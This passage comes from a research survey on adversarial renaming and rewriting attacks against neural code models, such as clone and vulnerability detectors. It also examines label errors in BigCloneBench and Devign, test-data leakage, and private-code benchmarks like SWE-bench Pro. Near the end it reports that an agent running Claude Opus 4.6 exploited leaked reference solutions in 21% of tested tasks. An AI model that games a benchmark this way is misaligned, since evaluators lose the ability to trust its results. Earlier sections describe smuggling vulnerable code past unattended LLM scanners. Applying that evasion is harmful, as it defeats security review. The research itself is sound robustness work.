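Yang and colleagues argue that unnatural examples matter little in practice because people review code before accepting it. They cite a study of Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or breaches of coding conventions. Rath and colleagues make the same argument about public repositories, where anyone can propose a change but a maintainer has to approve it.

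*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) assessed the naturalness of 1,178 semantic-preserving transformations, using criteria developed with professional developers. The assessors largely agreed that 58.8% were natural and 19.3% were unnatural, but did not reach such agreement on the remaining 22%. In tests of five neural techniques for fixing bugs, the unnatural transformations caused a false alarm rate of 25.2%.

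Calling these failures false alarms assumes that nobody will submit such code. That is reasonable for a repair tool used only on ordinary developers' code, but an attacker needs to write natural code only if somebody is going to read it. Sun and colleagues describe automated scanners that decide, without human review, whether code may enter a project. A variable name like `qmp_async_cmd_handler` would not raise suspicion there, because the scanner's operator never sees it.

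Other software can still flag strange code. Rath and colleagues avoid dead code partly because program analysis tools can find it, and Sun and colleagues exclude scanners that combine a language model with conventional analysis. An attacker may therefore have to get past a filter even if no person reads the code, but human ratings of naturalness are a poor guide to what that filter would reject.

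Naturalness ratings are not a very precise guide to human review either. ALERT's examples averaged close to 4 out of 5 in a study by Yang and colleagues, but about 4.5 in a similar study by Tian and colleagues with other programs and raters. Rath and colleagues showed ten participants brief illustrations of their rewrites, and all ten found them natural. But the actual output of their method, NatGVD, averaged twice as many lines as the original code, which a reviewer might well question. None of these three studies asked reviewers to accept or reject a proposed change.

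Annotators can also give high ratings to code that does not work. Jha and Reddy's annotators rated CodeAttack's programs 4.14 out of 5 on average for understandability, although the syntax check had found errors in roughly a quarter to two fifths of the sampled programs.

How natural an example must be therefore depends on who will read the code. For an unattended scanner, the success rate of an attack like MHM, which may use any name, is closer to the real risk than that of ALERT. For a tool that helps developers with their own code, MHM's rate exaggerates the problem. The choice of attack matters because MHM succeeded almost three times as often as ALERT in the re-run by Du and colleagues. Examples must be valid whoever reads the code, since someone trying to smuggle a vulnerability past a scanner gains nothing from a program that no longer compiles or no longer contains the vulnerability.

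## Audits of the public datasets

Even a valid rewrite of a program has to be scored against the dataset's label. A public dataset lets other teams run an attack on the same programs, but they also inherit its errors. Researchers who audited the most popular datasets found wrong labels, repeated programs and shortcuts that let a model score well without doing the task.

Wrong labels distort attack success rates less directly than they distort accuracy. If a rewrite leaves the correct answer to a yes-or-no question unchanged but changes the model's prediction, one of the two predictions must be wrong, whatever the label is. But attacks skip programs on which the model disagrees with the label, so wrong labels affect which programs get attacked. They can also make a correction look like a successful attack, if the model's first answer matches a wrong label and the rewrite moves the model to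 the right answer.

### BigCloneBench

BigCloneBench contains millions of labelled pairs of Java methods, but nobody checked the pairs when the dataset was built. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, describe how its creators chose 43 common tasks, such as "Copy File", and searched 25,000 open-source projects for methods that might perform them. Human judges then decided individually whether each method performed the task. The creators automatically labelled every pair of methods accepted for the same task as clones. For "Copy File" alone, 3,084 accepted methods and six model solutions give 4,772,505 clone pairs, more than half of the total.

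The judges' instructions let them accept a method that also did unrelated things. For example, one method uploads a file to an FTP server. The judges accepted it under both "Copy File" and "Connect to FTP Server", so it counts as a clone of every other method in either group. For 88% of the methods, only one judge made the decision.

The dataset groups its clones by how much text the two methods share. Pairs that share less than half their text make up 95.3% of all clones, and papers on code models commonly treat them as semantic clones, meaning code that does the same job in a different way. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul had already found signs of mislabelling in a 2022 study of a single task. In the newer study, they drew 406 of these low-overlap pairs from all 43 tasks, and both judged whether the two methods in each pair had the same main purpose. After discussing their disagreements, they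 accepted only 27 pairs as clones. Weighted by task size, this result implies that 93.9% of the low-overlap clones are mislabelled (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 96.2%).

That figure depends on the definition of a clone, and would be lower if any shared task were enough. But BigCloneBench's creators describe such clones as code that implements the same functionality. Even if every pair on which the two readers first disagreed were a genuine clone, 84.4% would still be mislabelled. Some errors do not depend on the definition. Both readers found that 219 of the 779 methods in the sample did not perform their labelled task in any form. For example, of two methods accepted under "Transpose a Matrix", one calculates distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

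Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also compared the labels with similarity scores from seven models that turn code into vectors. They measured how often a labelled clone pair scored higher than a labelled non-clone pair, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models reached 0.73 to 0.81 on a balanced version of BigCloneBench and about 0.94 or more on six other datasets, including Online Judge, which counts two programs as clones if they solve the same problem. The lower scores on BigCloneBench could also mean that it is harder, so the manual check is the stronger evidence.

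Yang and colleagues tested ALERT on 4,000 pairs from BigCloneBench, half of them labelled as clones. If the estimate carries over to their subset, roughly 1,800 of those 2,000 clones are mislabelled. Yet their CodeBERT model's predictions matched about 97% of the labels. The model had evidently learned to reproduce the dataset's labelling, perhaps by recognizing that two methods both relate to copying files. An attack on this model measures how stably it reproduces those labels, and a model that can tell whether two methods do the same job may be more or less stable. When the attack changes the answer on a mislabelled pair from "clone" to "not a clone", the new answer is correct.

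Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate that such mislabelling could weaken the claims of 128 of the 179 papers they reviewed. They do not conclude that all 128 are wrong, and they do not question BigCloneBench's original purpose of testing how many copied or lightly edited methods a conventional tool finds.

### Shared names in BigCloneBench

Identifier names give models a shortcut on BigCloneBench, which is directly relevant to renaming attacks. According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, Yu and colleagues (2022) found that the methods in the benchmark's semantic clone pairs usually contain the same identifier names. A simple linear model given only the names detected these clones about as well as specialized neural networks did. When Yu and colleagues removed the information in the names, the F1 scores of three such networks fell by 16% to 27%, even though the researchers had not searched for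 names that would mislead the networks.

A model trained on BigCloneBench may learn to treat shared names as a sign of a clone, and renaming variables in one of the two methods removes that sign. Part of a renaming attack's success on BigCloneBench may therefore come from how the dataset was assembled, and the same attack might do less well on a dataset where clones and non-clones share names equally often. The model's dependence on names is still a weakness, but the attack's success rate does not show how common that weakness is in clone detectors trained on other data.

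Shared names could also explain why StyleTransfer, which leaves names alone, almost never fooled the clone detectors in the re-run by Du and colleagues. They suspect that the detectors had learned to ignore rewritten statements, but a detector that mostly compares names would ignore them too. Running StyleTransfer and renaming attacks on a clone dataset with uninformative names would help decide between the two explanations.

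### Devign

Devign consists of 27,318 C functions from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. Its creators searched the projects' histories for commits (recorded changes) with security-related keywords and filtered the results by hand. They then labelled a function as vulnerable if a security fix had changed it, and 45.6% of the functions have this label.

Three audits of Devign drew random functions labelled vulnerable and read the commits that had changed them, but reached very different figures for label accuracy. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found 80% of the labels checked to be correct, *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) found 47%, and *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found 24%. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) still lists Devign among the benchmarks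 with manually validated data and relatively high label quality.

| Audit | Functions checked | Correct labels | When a "vulnerable" label counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 70 | 80% | the changed lines were relevant to the reported flaw; doubtful cases also counted |
| Risse and colleagues | 100 | 47% | the function itself was the source of the flaw |
| Ding and colleagues | 50 | 24% | the commit fixed a security flaw and the function itself was vulnerable; flaws spread over several functions did not count |

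Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a wide spread, since the 95% margins are only about 9 to 12 percentage points. Risse and colleagues suggest that Croft and colleagues got a higher figure partly because they also checked functions labelled secure, but Croft and colleagues state that they checked only functions labelled vulnerable. The more likely reason is the looser criterion, under which a function that calls vulnerable code could count as correctly labelled.

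Many wrong labels come from the assumption that a security fix changes only vulnerable functions. To fix a buffer overflow, for example, a programmer may add a size parameter to a function and then have to edit every function that calls it. Devign's method labels all of these functions vulnerable. Risse and colleagues traced 19 of the 50 wrong labels in their sample to such knock-on changes, 27 to commits that had not fixed a security flaw, and four to unrelated edits.

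These error rates make a detector's accuracy on Devign hard to interpret. Even if every "not vulnerable" label is right, a perfect detector would agree with only about 91% of all labels according to the first audit in the table, 76% according to the second and 65% according to the third. CodeBERT's clean accuracy in the ALERT paper, 63.76%, is close to the lowest of these figures. But Risse and colleagues reached 63.2% with a standard classifier that saw only how often each word occurs in a function, so a score near 65% doesn't show that a detector is nearly perfect.

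ALERT achieved its 53.62% success rate on Devign against a victim model that was hardly more accurate than a classifier using only word counts. Risse and colleagues did not prove that neural detectors rely on word counts, but if CodeBERT does, renaming is bound to affect it, since every new name changes the counts.

### Functions that cannot be judged alone

Risse and colleagues argue that better labels would not fix datasets like Devign, because a single function seldom contains enough information to tell whether it is vulnerable. One of their examples is a function that divides by a parameter called `num_splits`. The function crashes if the parameter is zero, but whether that can happen depends on the code that calls the function.

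In one audit, researchers confirmed 151 functions as vulnerable across Devign and two other datasets, 47 of them from Devign. To see the flaw in each one, they needed information from outside the function, most often about the functions it called or the values it received. For 82 of 90 functions labelled secure, they were also able to think of surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable.

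The usual definition of an adversarial example requires the model's first answer to be correct. That requirement means less if the function alone does not determine the answer, because a model that sees only the function can be right by luck or because of a pattern in the dataset. A high attack success rate then partly reflects a badly posed question. Changed predictions still matter in practice, because a tool that warns reviewers about risky functions should not withdraw the warning when somebody renames a variable. But they are weaker evidence that the model could detect the flaw before the attack and could not afterwards.

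### Repeated functions and cleaner data

Duplicates are a smaller problem in Devign than wrong labels. Croft and colleagues found that 10.1% of its functions had a near copy with the same label. When they removed test functions that had near copies in the training data, their detector's Matthews correlation coefficient (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.284 to 0.244. Ding and colleagues looked only for exact copies, ignoring formatting, and found that 0.6% of the vulnerable test functions had one in the training data. But they also found functions from the same commit on both sides of the split, including a commit that fixed the same flaw in several functions in the same way. Yang and colleagues used the same split, which was published with CodeXGLUE.

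Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, using two stricter labelling rules that were right for 86% and 92% of the functions they checked. They also removed duplicates, trained models on older commits and tested them on newer ones. Models did much worse on this dataset. In one test, CodeBERT recognized only about 13% of 564 vulnerable functions after fine-tuning on PrimeVul, which leaves about 74 that an attacker could try to hide. If an attack succeeds on 30% of those 74, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Better labels can therefore make an attack success rate less precise if the victim model gets few answers right.

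### The OWASP Benchmark

Synthetic programs avoid most labelling errors because their creators know which flaws they put in. Du and colleagues used a synthetic dataset, the OWASP Benchmark. They took 13,041 programs from version 1.1 for training, and each of their three models classified more than 97% of the test programs correctly.

High accuracy on synthetic programs may mean only that the programs resemble each other. Croft and colleagues audited Juliet, a synthetic collection of C and C++ test cases, but not OWASP. They found no wrong labels in a sample of 70 Juliet functions. However, about 84% of Juliet's functions had a near copy with the same label, because its creators made new cases by slightly changing existing ones. After Croft and colleagues removed the test functions that had near copies in the training data, the detector found 15% fewer of the vulnerable functions.

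Missing context is also a problem in Juliet. A quarter of its functions have an exact copy with the opposite label. Many of these are helper functions that are unsafe only when they receive certain values, so they appear in both the vulnerable and the safe version of a test case.

If OWASP's programs are similarly repetitive, a model can reach 98% by recognizing familiar templates. Attacks that keep a program close to its template would then usually fail, and attacks that introduce strange names would succeed more often. The re-run fits this pattern, since ALERT almost always failed against CodeBERT and MHM succeeded more than half the time, though the difference in names explains some of that gap on any dataset. Devign and OWASP have opposite faults, and neither lets researchers measure how well an attack would work against a detector that reliably finds flaws in real software.

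### Google Code Jam

For authorship attribution, researchers use solutions to Google's programming contest, Code Jam. The labels are reliable, since each file comes from a contestant's account, but contest code has its own conventions. Yang and colleagues started with 700 Python files, ten by each of 70 authors. They noticed that some were actually C++ files and removed them, which left 660. The 40 removed files are equivalent to four authors' work, and later papers give the number of authors as either 66 or 70. With 528 files for training, there are about eight examples per author.

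*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined the C++ version with 204 authors. Most contestants copied a personal template of useful code into every solution, often without using it. Two attribution methods had learned to recognize these templates. When the researchers removed unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. After they retrained the methods without unused code, accuracy was only 6% to 7% lower than at the start, so the methods could also identify authors by other features.

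An attack on a model that relies on templates could succeed by changing a few lines that do nothing, or fail because it changed everything except the template. Either result would reveal little about how well the model recognizes programming style. Quiring and colleagues, who attacked models trained on C++ files from the same contest, reduced the problem by reformatting all files and expanding macros, the abbreviations that some contestants define to save typing. The audit does not cover the Python files, so it is unclear how much templates affected the success rates of ALERT and later attacks on that set.

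### CodeSearchNet and java-small

CodeSearchNet pairs open-source functions with the comments that programmers wrote for them, which makes it suitable for code search and summarization. Papers on method naming often use java-small, a collection of open-source Java projects. The labels in both datasets come from ordinary programming, so nobody had to judge them one by one, but a comment may be vague or a method name badly chosen.

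The main concern with such collections is copied code. Programmers reuse functions from other projects, and a copy can end up in both the training and the test data. Croft and colleagues found near copies in all four vulnerability datasets they audited. They used a tool by Allamanis (2019), whose study, they report, found that copies shared between training and test data were the most significant kind of duplicate in software engineering research. Removing such copies lowered the detector's score by 82% on D2A, where almost every function had a near copy, but made no difference on Big-Vul, where 17% of functions had one. The share of copies alone therefore does not show how much they inflate a score on CodeSearchNet or java-small, so researchers have to remove the copies and test again.

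Tests of code search usually label one snippet as the right answer to each query and all others as irrelevant. According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that in another code search dataset, CoSQA+, 36.7% of the snippets that answered at least one query answered two or more. If the labels mark a useful snippet as irrelevant, an attack that moves it up the ranking may count as a success even though the user still gets good code.

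### Several datasets under one name

Papers that report results on BigCloneBench may have used very different collections of pairs. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul describe four of the versions below. The last is the subset that Yang and colleagues made for ALERT.

| Version | Clone pairs | Non-clone pairs | Share of clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release, 10 tasks | 6,164,953 | 258,574 | 96% |
| Later release, 43 tasks | 8,584,153 | 279,032 | 97% |
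| TBCCD, made for a neural clone detector | 336,498 | 2,080,088 | 14% |
| CodeXGLUE | 561,521 | 1,170,339 | 32% |
| ALERT subset | about 49,000 | about 49,000 | 50% |

A model that always answers "clone" gets an F1 score of 98.4% on the full later release, but it would be right only half the time on a balanced subset. No attack could change its answers on either dataset.

The non-clones also differ. In the original releases, a non-clone pair combines a model solution for a task with a method that judges had rejected for that task. TBCCD added pairs of methods from different tasks on the assumption that these could not be clones, which is not always true, since a method that copies a directory also copies files. CodeXGLUE contains more than four times as many non-clones as the first release, and Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul could not find out how they were produced. About 40% of the clone pairs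 in CodeXGLUE repeat other pairs in the dataset.

To keep their experiment manageable, Yang and colleagues balanced the two classes and drew 90,102 training pairs and 4,000 test pairs at random from BigCloneBench. Du and colleagues reused this sample. Someone who draws a new one would train a different victim model and test it on different pairs.

Because pairs were selected at random, most methods in the test pairs have probably also appeared in training, with other partners. The first release has only about 6,000 methods that judges had accepted for a task, so the roughly 45,000 clone pairs in the training set could include each of them about 15 times on average. TBCCD's split avoids this overlap because the methods were divided before pairs were formed, with 8,134 for training and 500 each for validation and testing. A model tested on the ALERT subset may recognize individual methods by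 their names, whereas a model tested on TBCCD's split must handle methods it has not seen. Success rates on the two versions therefore measure different things, even if the attack and the type of model are identical.

Papers also report different sizes for Devign. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) lists 48,687 functions, 78% more than the 27,318 that both Yang and colleagues and Croft and colleagues used.

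### Public test code in training data

Large language models add another source of overlap, because their developers collect training text from the same public sites that dataset creators use. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul cite a 2025 study of data leakage in 83 software engineering benchmarks, led by a different Zhou from the one behind ACCENT. It reported a leakage ratio of 55.7% for BigCloneBench, the second highest among the 83. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also report that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing real software bugs, in 2026 because some of its tests rejected correct solutions and the training data of leading models was severely contaminated.

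How much a leak helps a model depends on whether the pre-training data included the answers as well as the inputs. Pre-training data that contains a Java method from BigCloneBench does not necessarily contain the dataset's labels for which pairs are clones. In CodeSearchNet, the comment that serves as the reference summary normally sits right next to the function in the source file, so the two leak together. Published solutions to programming problems also leak the answer.

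Leakage can push measured robustness in either direction. Suppose a model without leaked data answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and an attack flips 60 of them, a success rate of 10%. Leakage then allows the model to answer another 200 questions from memory. The numbers are invented, but they show how the outcome depends on whether memory survives the rewrite:

| | Correct before attack | Flipped | Attack success rate | Correct after attack |
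|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 600 | 60 | 10% | 540 |
| Leakage, renaming disrupts half of the memorized answers | 800 | 160 | 20% | 640 |
| Leakage, all memorized answers survive renaming | 800 | 60 | 7.5% | 740 |

Leakage raises the attack success rate in the second row, making the model look less robust, and lowers it in the third, making the model look more robust. In both rows, leakage increases the number of correct answers after the attack, which makes the model look better. If one of two models has seen more of the test data, a paper that reports only one of these measures can therefore mislead readers about which model is more robust.

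Which row applies depends on how a model responds to a familiar program with new names, and a leakage ratio like the one for BigCloneBench does not measure that. The response may well differ between models. In the tests by Spiess and colleagues, for example, renaming hurt GPT-5.2's performance far more than Gemini 3 Pro's. If both had memorized the original programs, no single correction for leakage would fit both, though a hidden test set would avoid the problem.

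## Evidence from private code

Code that was never public largely avoids the leakage problem and may be closer to the code companies use these tools on. The most detailed comparison of public and private code comes from Microsoft, but it measures accuracy without attacks.

### Microsoft's C# and C++

In *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data* (2024), Ahmed, Bird and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, Code-Davinci-002 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on open-source code and on code from Microsoft's largest code bases. They checked by hand that the Microsoft files were not open source and did not come from products whose code the company had partly published. The open-source functions came from the most popular C# and C++ projects on GitHub. They removed duplicates and functions of more than 400 tokens from both groups.

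The models had to predict the next token, complete a line, summarize a function and write a function from its summary. Ahmed and colleagues used 10,000 samples per language and source for each of the first two tasks and 1,000 for each of the last two. For these last two tasks, the prompt included four worked examples from the same source as the test function, chosen either at random or by searching for similar functions. The table shows the results for Code-Davinci-002.

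| Task and score | C#, open source | C#, Microsoft | C++, open source | C++, Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, correct | 71.32% | 71.59% | 71.93% | 64.42% |
| Whole line, exactly right | 24.49% | 25.07% | 33.46% | 21.63% |
| Summary, BLEU, random examples | 16.98 | 18.08 | 15.67 | 13.11 |
| Summary, BLEU, similar examples | 21.15 | 21.96 | 26.64 | 16.74 |
| Function, CodeBLEU, random examples | 29.88 | 23.55 | 16.90 | 13.27 |
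| Function, CodeBLEU, similar examples | 30.23 | 24.84 | 23.19 | 15.28 |

Performance on C# barely changed in the first three tasks, but C++ performance was lower for Microsoft's code in every row. The exception was writing whole functions, where CodeBLEU with random examples was about a fifth lower for Microsoft's code in both languages. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed a smaller drop on C++ tokens, from 62.42% to 58.38%, and almost none on exact lines.

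The C# results suggest that memorizing public code did little to raise the models' completion scores. If it had raised them much, the models should have done worse on Microsoft's C# code, unless that code was just enough easier to make up the difference. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how much current models memorize.

The largest gap for summaries, 26.64 against 16.74, may be due to the number of examples available rather than to the test functions. The search for similar examples drew on 142,195 open-source C++ functions but only 6,643 from Microsoft. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this. In another experiment, they searched both collections for examples similar to Microsoft's functions, and the score rose only from 16.74 to 17.28. A larger collection was therefore not enough to close the gap, apparently because open-source C++ offered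 few useful examples for Microsoft's code.

### Names that models have not seen

In their abstract, Ahmed and colleagues attribute the C++ gap to identifiers, but in their conclusion they call the causes inconclusive. The main evidence comes from next-token prediction, where Code-Davinci-002 predicted 58.99% of identifiers correctly in open-source C++ and 46.15% in Microsoft's. For other tokens, such as keywords and operators, accuracy fell from 79.76% to 73.90%. In C#, neither figure changed by more than half a percentage point.

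Accuracy fell less on other tokens than on identifiers, but most tokens are not identifiers, so the smaller drop still contributes much of the overall fall. Identifiers account for about 55% of the fall in C++ accuracy when each kind of token is weighted by how often it occurred in the test, and the share is almost the same for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of the remaining 45% may come from names too, since an unfamiliar name can make the tokens after it harder to predict.

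Identifiers in Microsoft's C++ also split into more tokens than those in open-source C++, although the functions are not longer. When the search covered both collections, 32.75% of its C++ examples came from Microsoft's code, which made up only 4.5% of the available functions. For C#, the figures were 20.85% and 15.7%. Microsoft's C++ evidently resembles other Microsoft C++ far more than it resembles public code. Ahmed and colleagues do not know whether this is due to the company, the particular projects or the age of the code.

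Renaming attacks change identifiers, which seem to be one of the main differences between public and private C++, so their success rates may be higher or lower on private code than on public code. This is an inference, since Ahmed and colleagues ran no attack. A company's unfamiliar names may make a model less confident before any attack, which would make its answers easier to change. But if the model gets little information from those names, it may lose little when an attack replaces them. ALERT might even help the model, because it takes its substitutes from a model pre-trained on public code and could replace an obscure in-house name with a familiar one.

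### A bug detector at a payment company

A Java bug detector also did worse on private code than on public code in *Learning Off-By-One Mistakes*, a study by Sellik, van Paridon and colleagues (2021). They trained it to find off-by-one mistakes, such as `<` where the programmer needed `<=`, and created the faulty examples by altering correct open-source methods. It found 42.34% of such planted mistakes in other open-source projects but only 24.66% in the code of Adyen, a payment company.

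The detector flagged 36 methods in Adyen's live code. None contained a confirmed bug, though developers agreed that seven needed tidying up. The private code may not explain this result, because the detector also did badly on real bugs in public code. At the same confidence threshold, a version trained only on open-source code found just one of 41 of those bugs. Adyen's code had also been reviewed and tested, so it may have contained few such bugs.

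### An experiment to fill the gap

Neither study included an attack, and the experiments with MHM, ALERT, CODA and Strike all used public datasets. A direct test would run the same attack against the same model on public and proprietary functions in one language. The public and proprietary functions should be similar in length and number of identifiers, because both affect success rates. Predicting a program's output, the task Spiess and colleagues used, would be convenient because running the program gives the correct answer without manual labeling.

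Three additions would make the result easier to interpret:

- A group of public functions written after the model's training ended. If the attack succeeds equally often on old and new public code but not on proprietary code, leakage is an unlikely explanation.
- Two runs of the attack, one with substitute names from public projects and one with names from the company's own code.
- A version of every function with neutral names such as `var1`. If names cause the gap in clean accuracy between public and private code, it should shrink in this version.

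The experiment would need roughly 1,400 correctly answered functions in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 30% from one of 35%, and more if many functions came from the same project.

The company could publish the attack, the public functions and a table listing each proprietary function's length, number of identifiers, queries used and outcome, without releasing its own code. Outsiders could then rerun the attack on the public functions and check the arithmetic for the proprietary ones, though they would still have to trust the company that the altered proprietary programs were valid.

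### SWE-bench Pro's three parts

Benchmarks for coding agents already combine public and private code. SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, gives an agent a code base and a description of a bug or missing feature. The agent has to write a change that passes a set of tests. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided its 1,865 tasks into three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Source | What Scale publishes |
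|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | neither tasks nor scores |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private code bases bought from startups | scores only |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. But the files are still on public websites, so the licence makes leakage less likely but doesn't prevent it.

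The paper's scores on public and commercial tasks are probably not comparable. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the commercial ones, and GPT-5 solved 41.8% and 15.7%. The paper gives a limit of 50 turns for every model, but its public scores match those on Scale's leaderboard, where most models had up to 250 turns and no limit on cost.

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page reports much smaller gaps. The first two rows of the next table show the page's own comparison. The other rows combine its public scores for newer models with commercial scores that Morph, a company that sells coding tools, copied from Scale's private leaderboard in September 2026. The margins show only sampling error.

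| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap in points, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 ± 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |

All five models did worse on the commercial tasks, but the drops for the two Claude models could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on public code but lower on commercial code, where the difference is within the margin of error.

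The commercial tasks may be harder than the public ones, so a gap between the two scores does not show that a model memorized the public tasks. The held-out part could help separate these explanations because it consists of the same kind of code as the public part. A lower score on the held-out part would suggest that publishing the tasks had inflated the public scores. A further drop on the commercial tasks would suggest that the commercial code itself lowers scores, either because the model had never seen it or because it is harder to work with. Scale has collected the data for this comparison but does not plan to put the held-out scores on its public leaderboards.

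### What inspection can find

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that OpenAI withdrew this recommendation after auditing SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents and researchers judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review by five software engineers per task put the number at 249. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the task description had left out, and others accepted incomplete solutions.

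OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. If the same is true of the commercial part, around 80 of its 276 tasks are broken, but outsiders cannot identify them. The two parts may also have different error rates, which would explain some of the gap in scores. Scale can at least correct the public part. Morph reports that Scale released a validated version with 642 tasks in September 2026, and *ContextWeaver* (2026) gives the same number for the public release.

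According to Morph, an outside user also found that the environment in which agents work on the public tasks contained each project's full change history, including the reference solution. In that user's test of 100 tasks, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21% of cases. If the tasks had been private, the fault would still have existed, but fewer people could have found it.

Attack research depends on the same kind of access. It allowed Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul to discover wrong labels in BigCloneBench, and Hort and colleagues to find broken transformations. It also lets researchers test a new attack on the same programs as an older one.

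### Private code under licence

A company can also let researchers license its code. *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) describes a collection of 4,687 repositories with 1.03 billion lines, including blank lines and comments. Fermatix AI obtained them through contracts with software agencies, technology companies and studios, which had to confirm that they owned the code and that people had written most of it. Fermatix says the repositories were never on public hosting sites, which makes the code unlikely to have already appeared in public training data.

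CIDR (Curated Industrial Developer Repository) would suit renaming experiments in one important respect. To anonymize the code, Fermatix changed comments and text strings but left identifiers alone. Other features make it less suitable:

- CIDR has no labels for vulnerabilities or clones, so researchers would have to add their own or choose a task that does not need them.
- About 74% of the repositories catalogued in July 2026 have no automated tests, which makes it hard to check whether a rewrite preserved the program's behaviour.
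- PHP and JavaScript account for 68% of the lines, whereas attack papers mostly use Java, Python, C and C++. The collection still contains about 29 million lines of Python and 10 million of Java.

Access to CIDR requires a commercial agreement with Fermatix, which pays the original owners a royalty for each line of code. Licensees may not redistribute the data. Two teams with licences could run attacks on the same programs, but a reader without a licence could not check their results. CIDR's intended uses also include training language models, so it may not stay unseen by the models under test. A team that attacks a commercial model would have to find out whether its developer also holds a licence.

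CIDR's web applications may also have little in common with Microsoft's C++ or Adyen's payment system, so results on one company's code may not hold for another's. Savenkov fine-tuned a small model on CIDR and found that it became better at predicting unseen TypeScript and PHP from the collection, but slightly worse at JavaScript. The experiment had no comparison model trained on the same amount of public code, so it does not show whether the private origin of the data mattered.

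For *IndustryCode*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote private production code from fields such as finance and aerospace into 125 main problems with 579 parts. They altered the original code and made it harder so that models could not rely on memory, and they promised to release the problems. Outsiders will be able to inspect the problems once they are released, but later models can also train on them. The rewriting may also remove the naming habits and other quirks that made the original code worth testing.

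Public code can also be new to a model if it is recent enough. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes the benchmarks SWE-rebench, which keeps collecting new tasks from GitHub, and DeepSWE, which has 113 newly written tasks whose solutions were never added to the public projects. Anyone can inspect these tasks, but they stay new only until developers train the next models.

### How a hidden test set would work for attacks

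Testing an attack on hidden programs is more complicated than scoring a model on them, because the attack has to read each program and query the model repeatedly. Researchers would therefore develop their attack on public examples in the same format and send the finished code to the operator. The operator would run it without internet access against fixed copies of the victim models and check that the altered programs were valid. The operator would return only totals, because the altered programs would reveal almost all of the hidden code.

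A team that can submit as often as it likes can learn something even from totals. Suppose a team submits 100 versions of an attack, each with a true success rate of 30%, to a test set of 400 programs. If the results vary independently, the best version will score about 36% on average by luck alone. The gain from luck would be smaller in practice because all versions face the same programs, but the operator should still limit the number of submissions.

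Commercial models create a different problem, because the operator has to send the hidden code to the company that runs the model. Deng and colleagues restricted their detailed analysis to the public tasks to avoid leaking the commercial ones. They still had to run the commercial tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to get scores. The operator can keep the reference solutions on its own computers, but when an agent succeeds, the model's output contains a working solution.

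An attack exposes hidden code to the provider far more often than a single test does. In the re-run by Du and colleagues, MHM averaged 1,614 queries per program, and each query contains a nearly complete copy of the program. At that rate, attacking 1,000 hidden programs would send the provider about 1.6 million near copies.

Operators can reduce this risk in several ways:

- **Local models:** Running models with downloadable weights on the operator's own computers keeps the code in-house, but excludes most of the strongest models.
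- **Contracts:** A provider can agree not to store the queries or train on them, though the operator has little means of checking.
- **Fewer queries:** The operator can run the search on a local stand-in model and send only the finished adversarial examples to the commercial one, as Wang and colleagues did for code search. This measures how well an attack transfers between models, which may be less often than a direct search would succeed.
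- **Marker strings:** A unique string in the hidden files can reveal a leak if a later model reproduces it. It cannot prevent the leak, and a model that does not reproduce the string may still have trained on the files.
- **Replacement:** The operator can retire programs after sending them to a provider and publish them for others to inspect. New programs then have to be similar enough for old and new scores to be comparable.

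## Experiments that change the model

The same attack can succeed far more often against one model than another, even on the same programs. When Du and colleagues ran ACCENT on clone detection, it succeeded on 51.64% of pairs against PLBART but only 21.58% against CodeBERT. Architecture may explain such a gap, but so may the code each model was trained on, how it splits names into tokens, or how confident it was before the attack.

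Architecture is a convincing explanation for differences in robustness when it determines what input a model can use. For example, the statement-rewriting attack NatGVD fooled a detector that takes programs as graphs far more often than one that takes them as text. Differences among the three transformer designs are harder to attribute to architecture, because all three can take the same text as input.

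### One model per design

Du and colleagues attacked one model of each design. The table shows success rates averaged over their five attacks.

| Model | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Code summarization | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT (encoder-only) | 23.72% | 26.52% | 63.41% | 37.88% |
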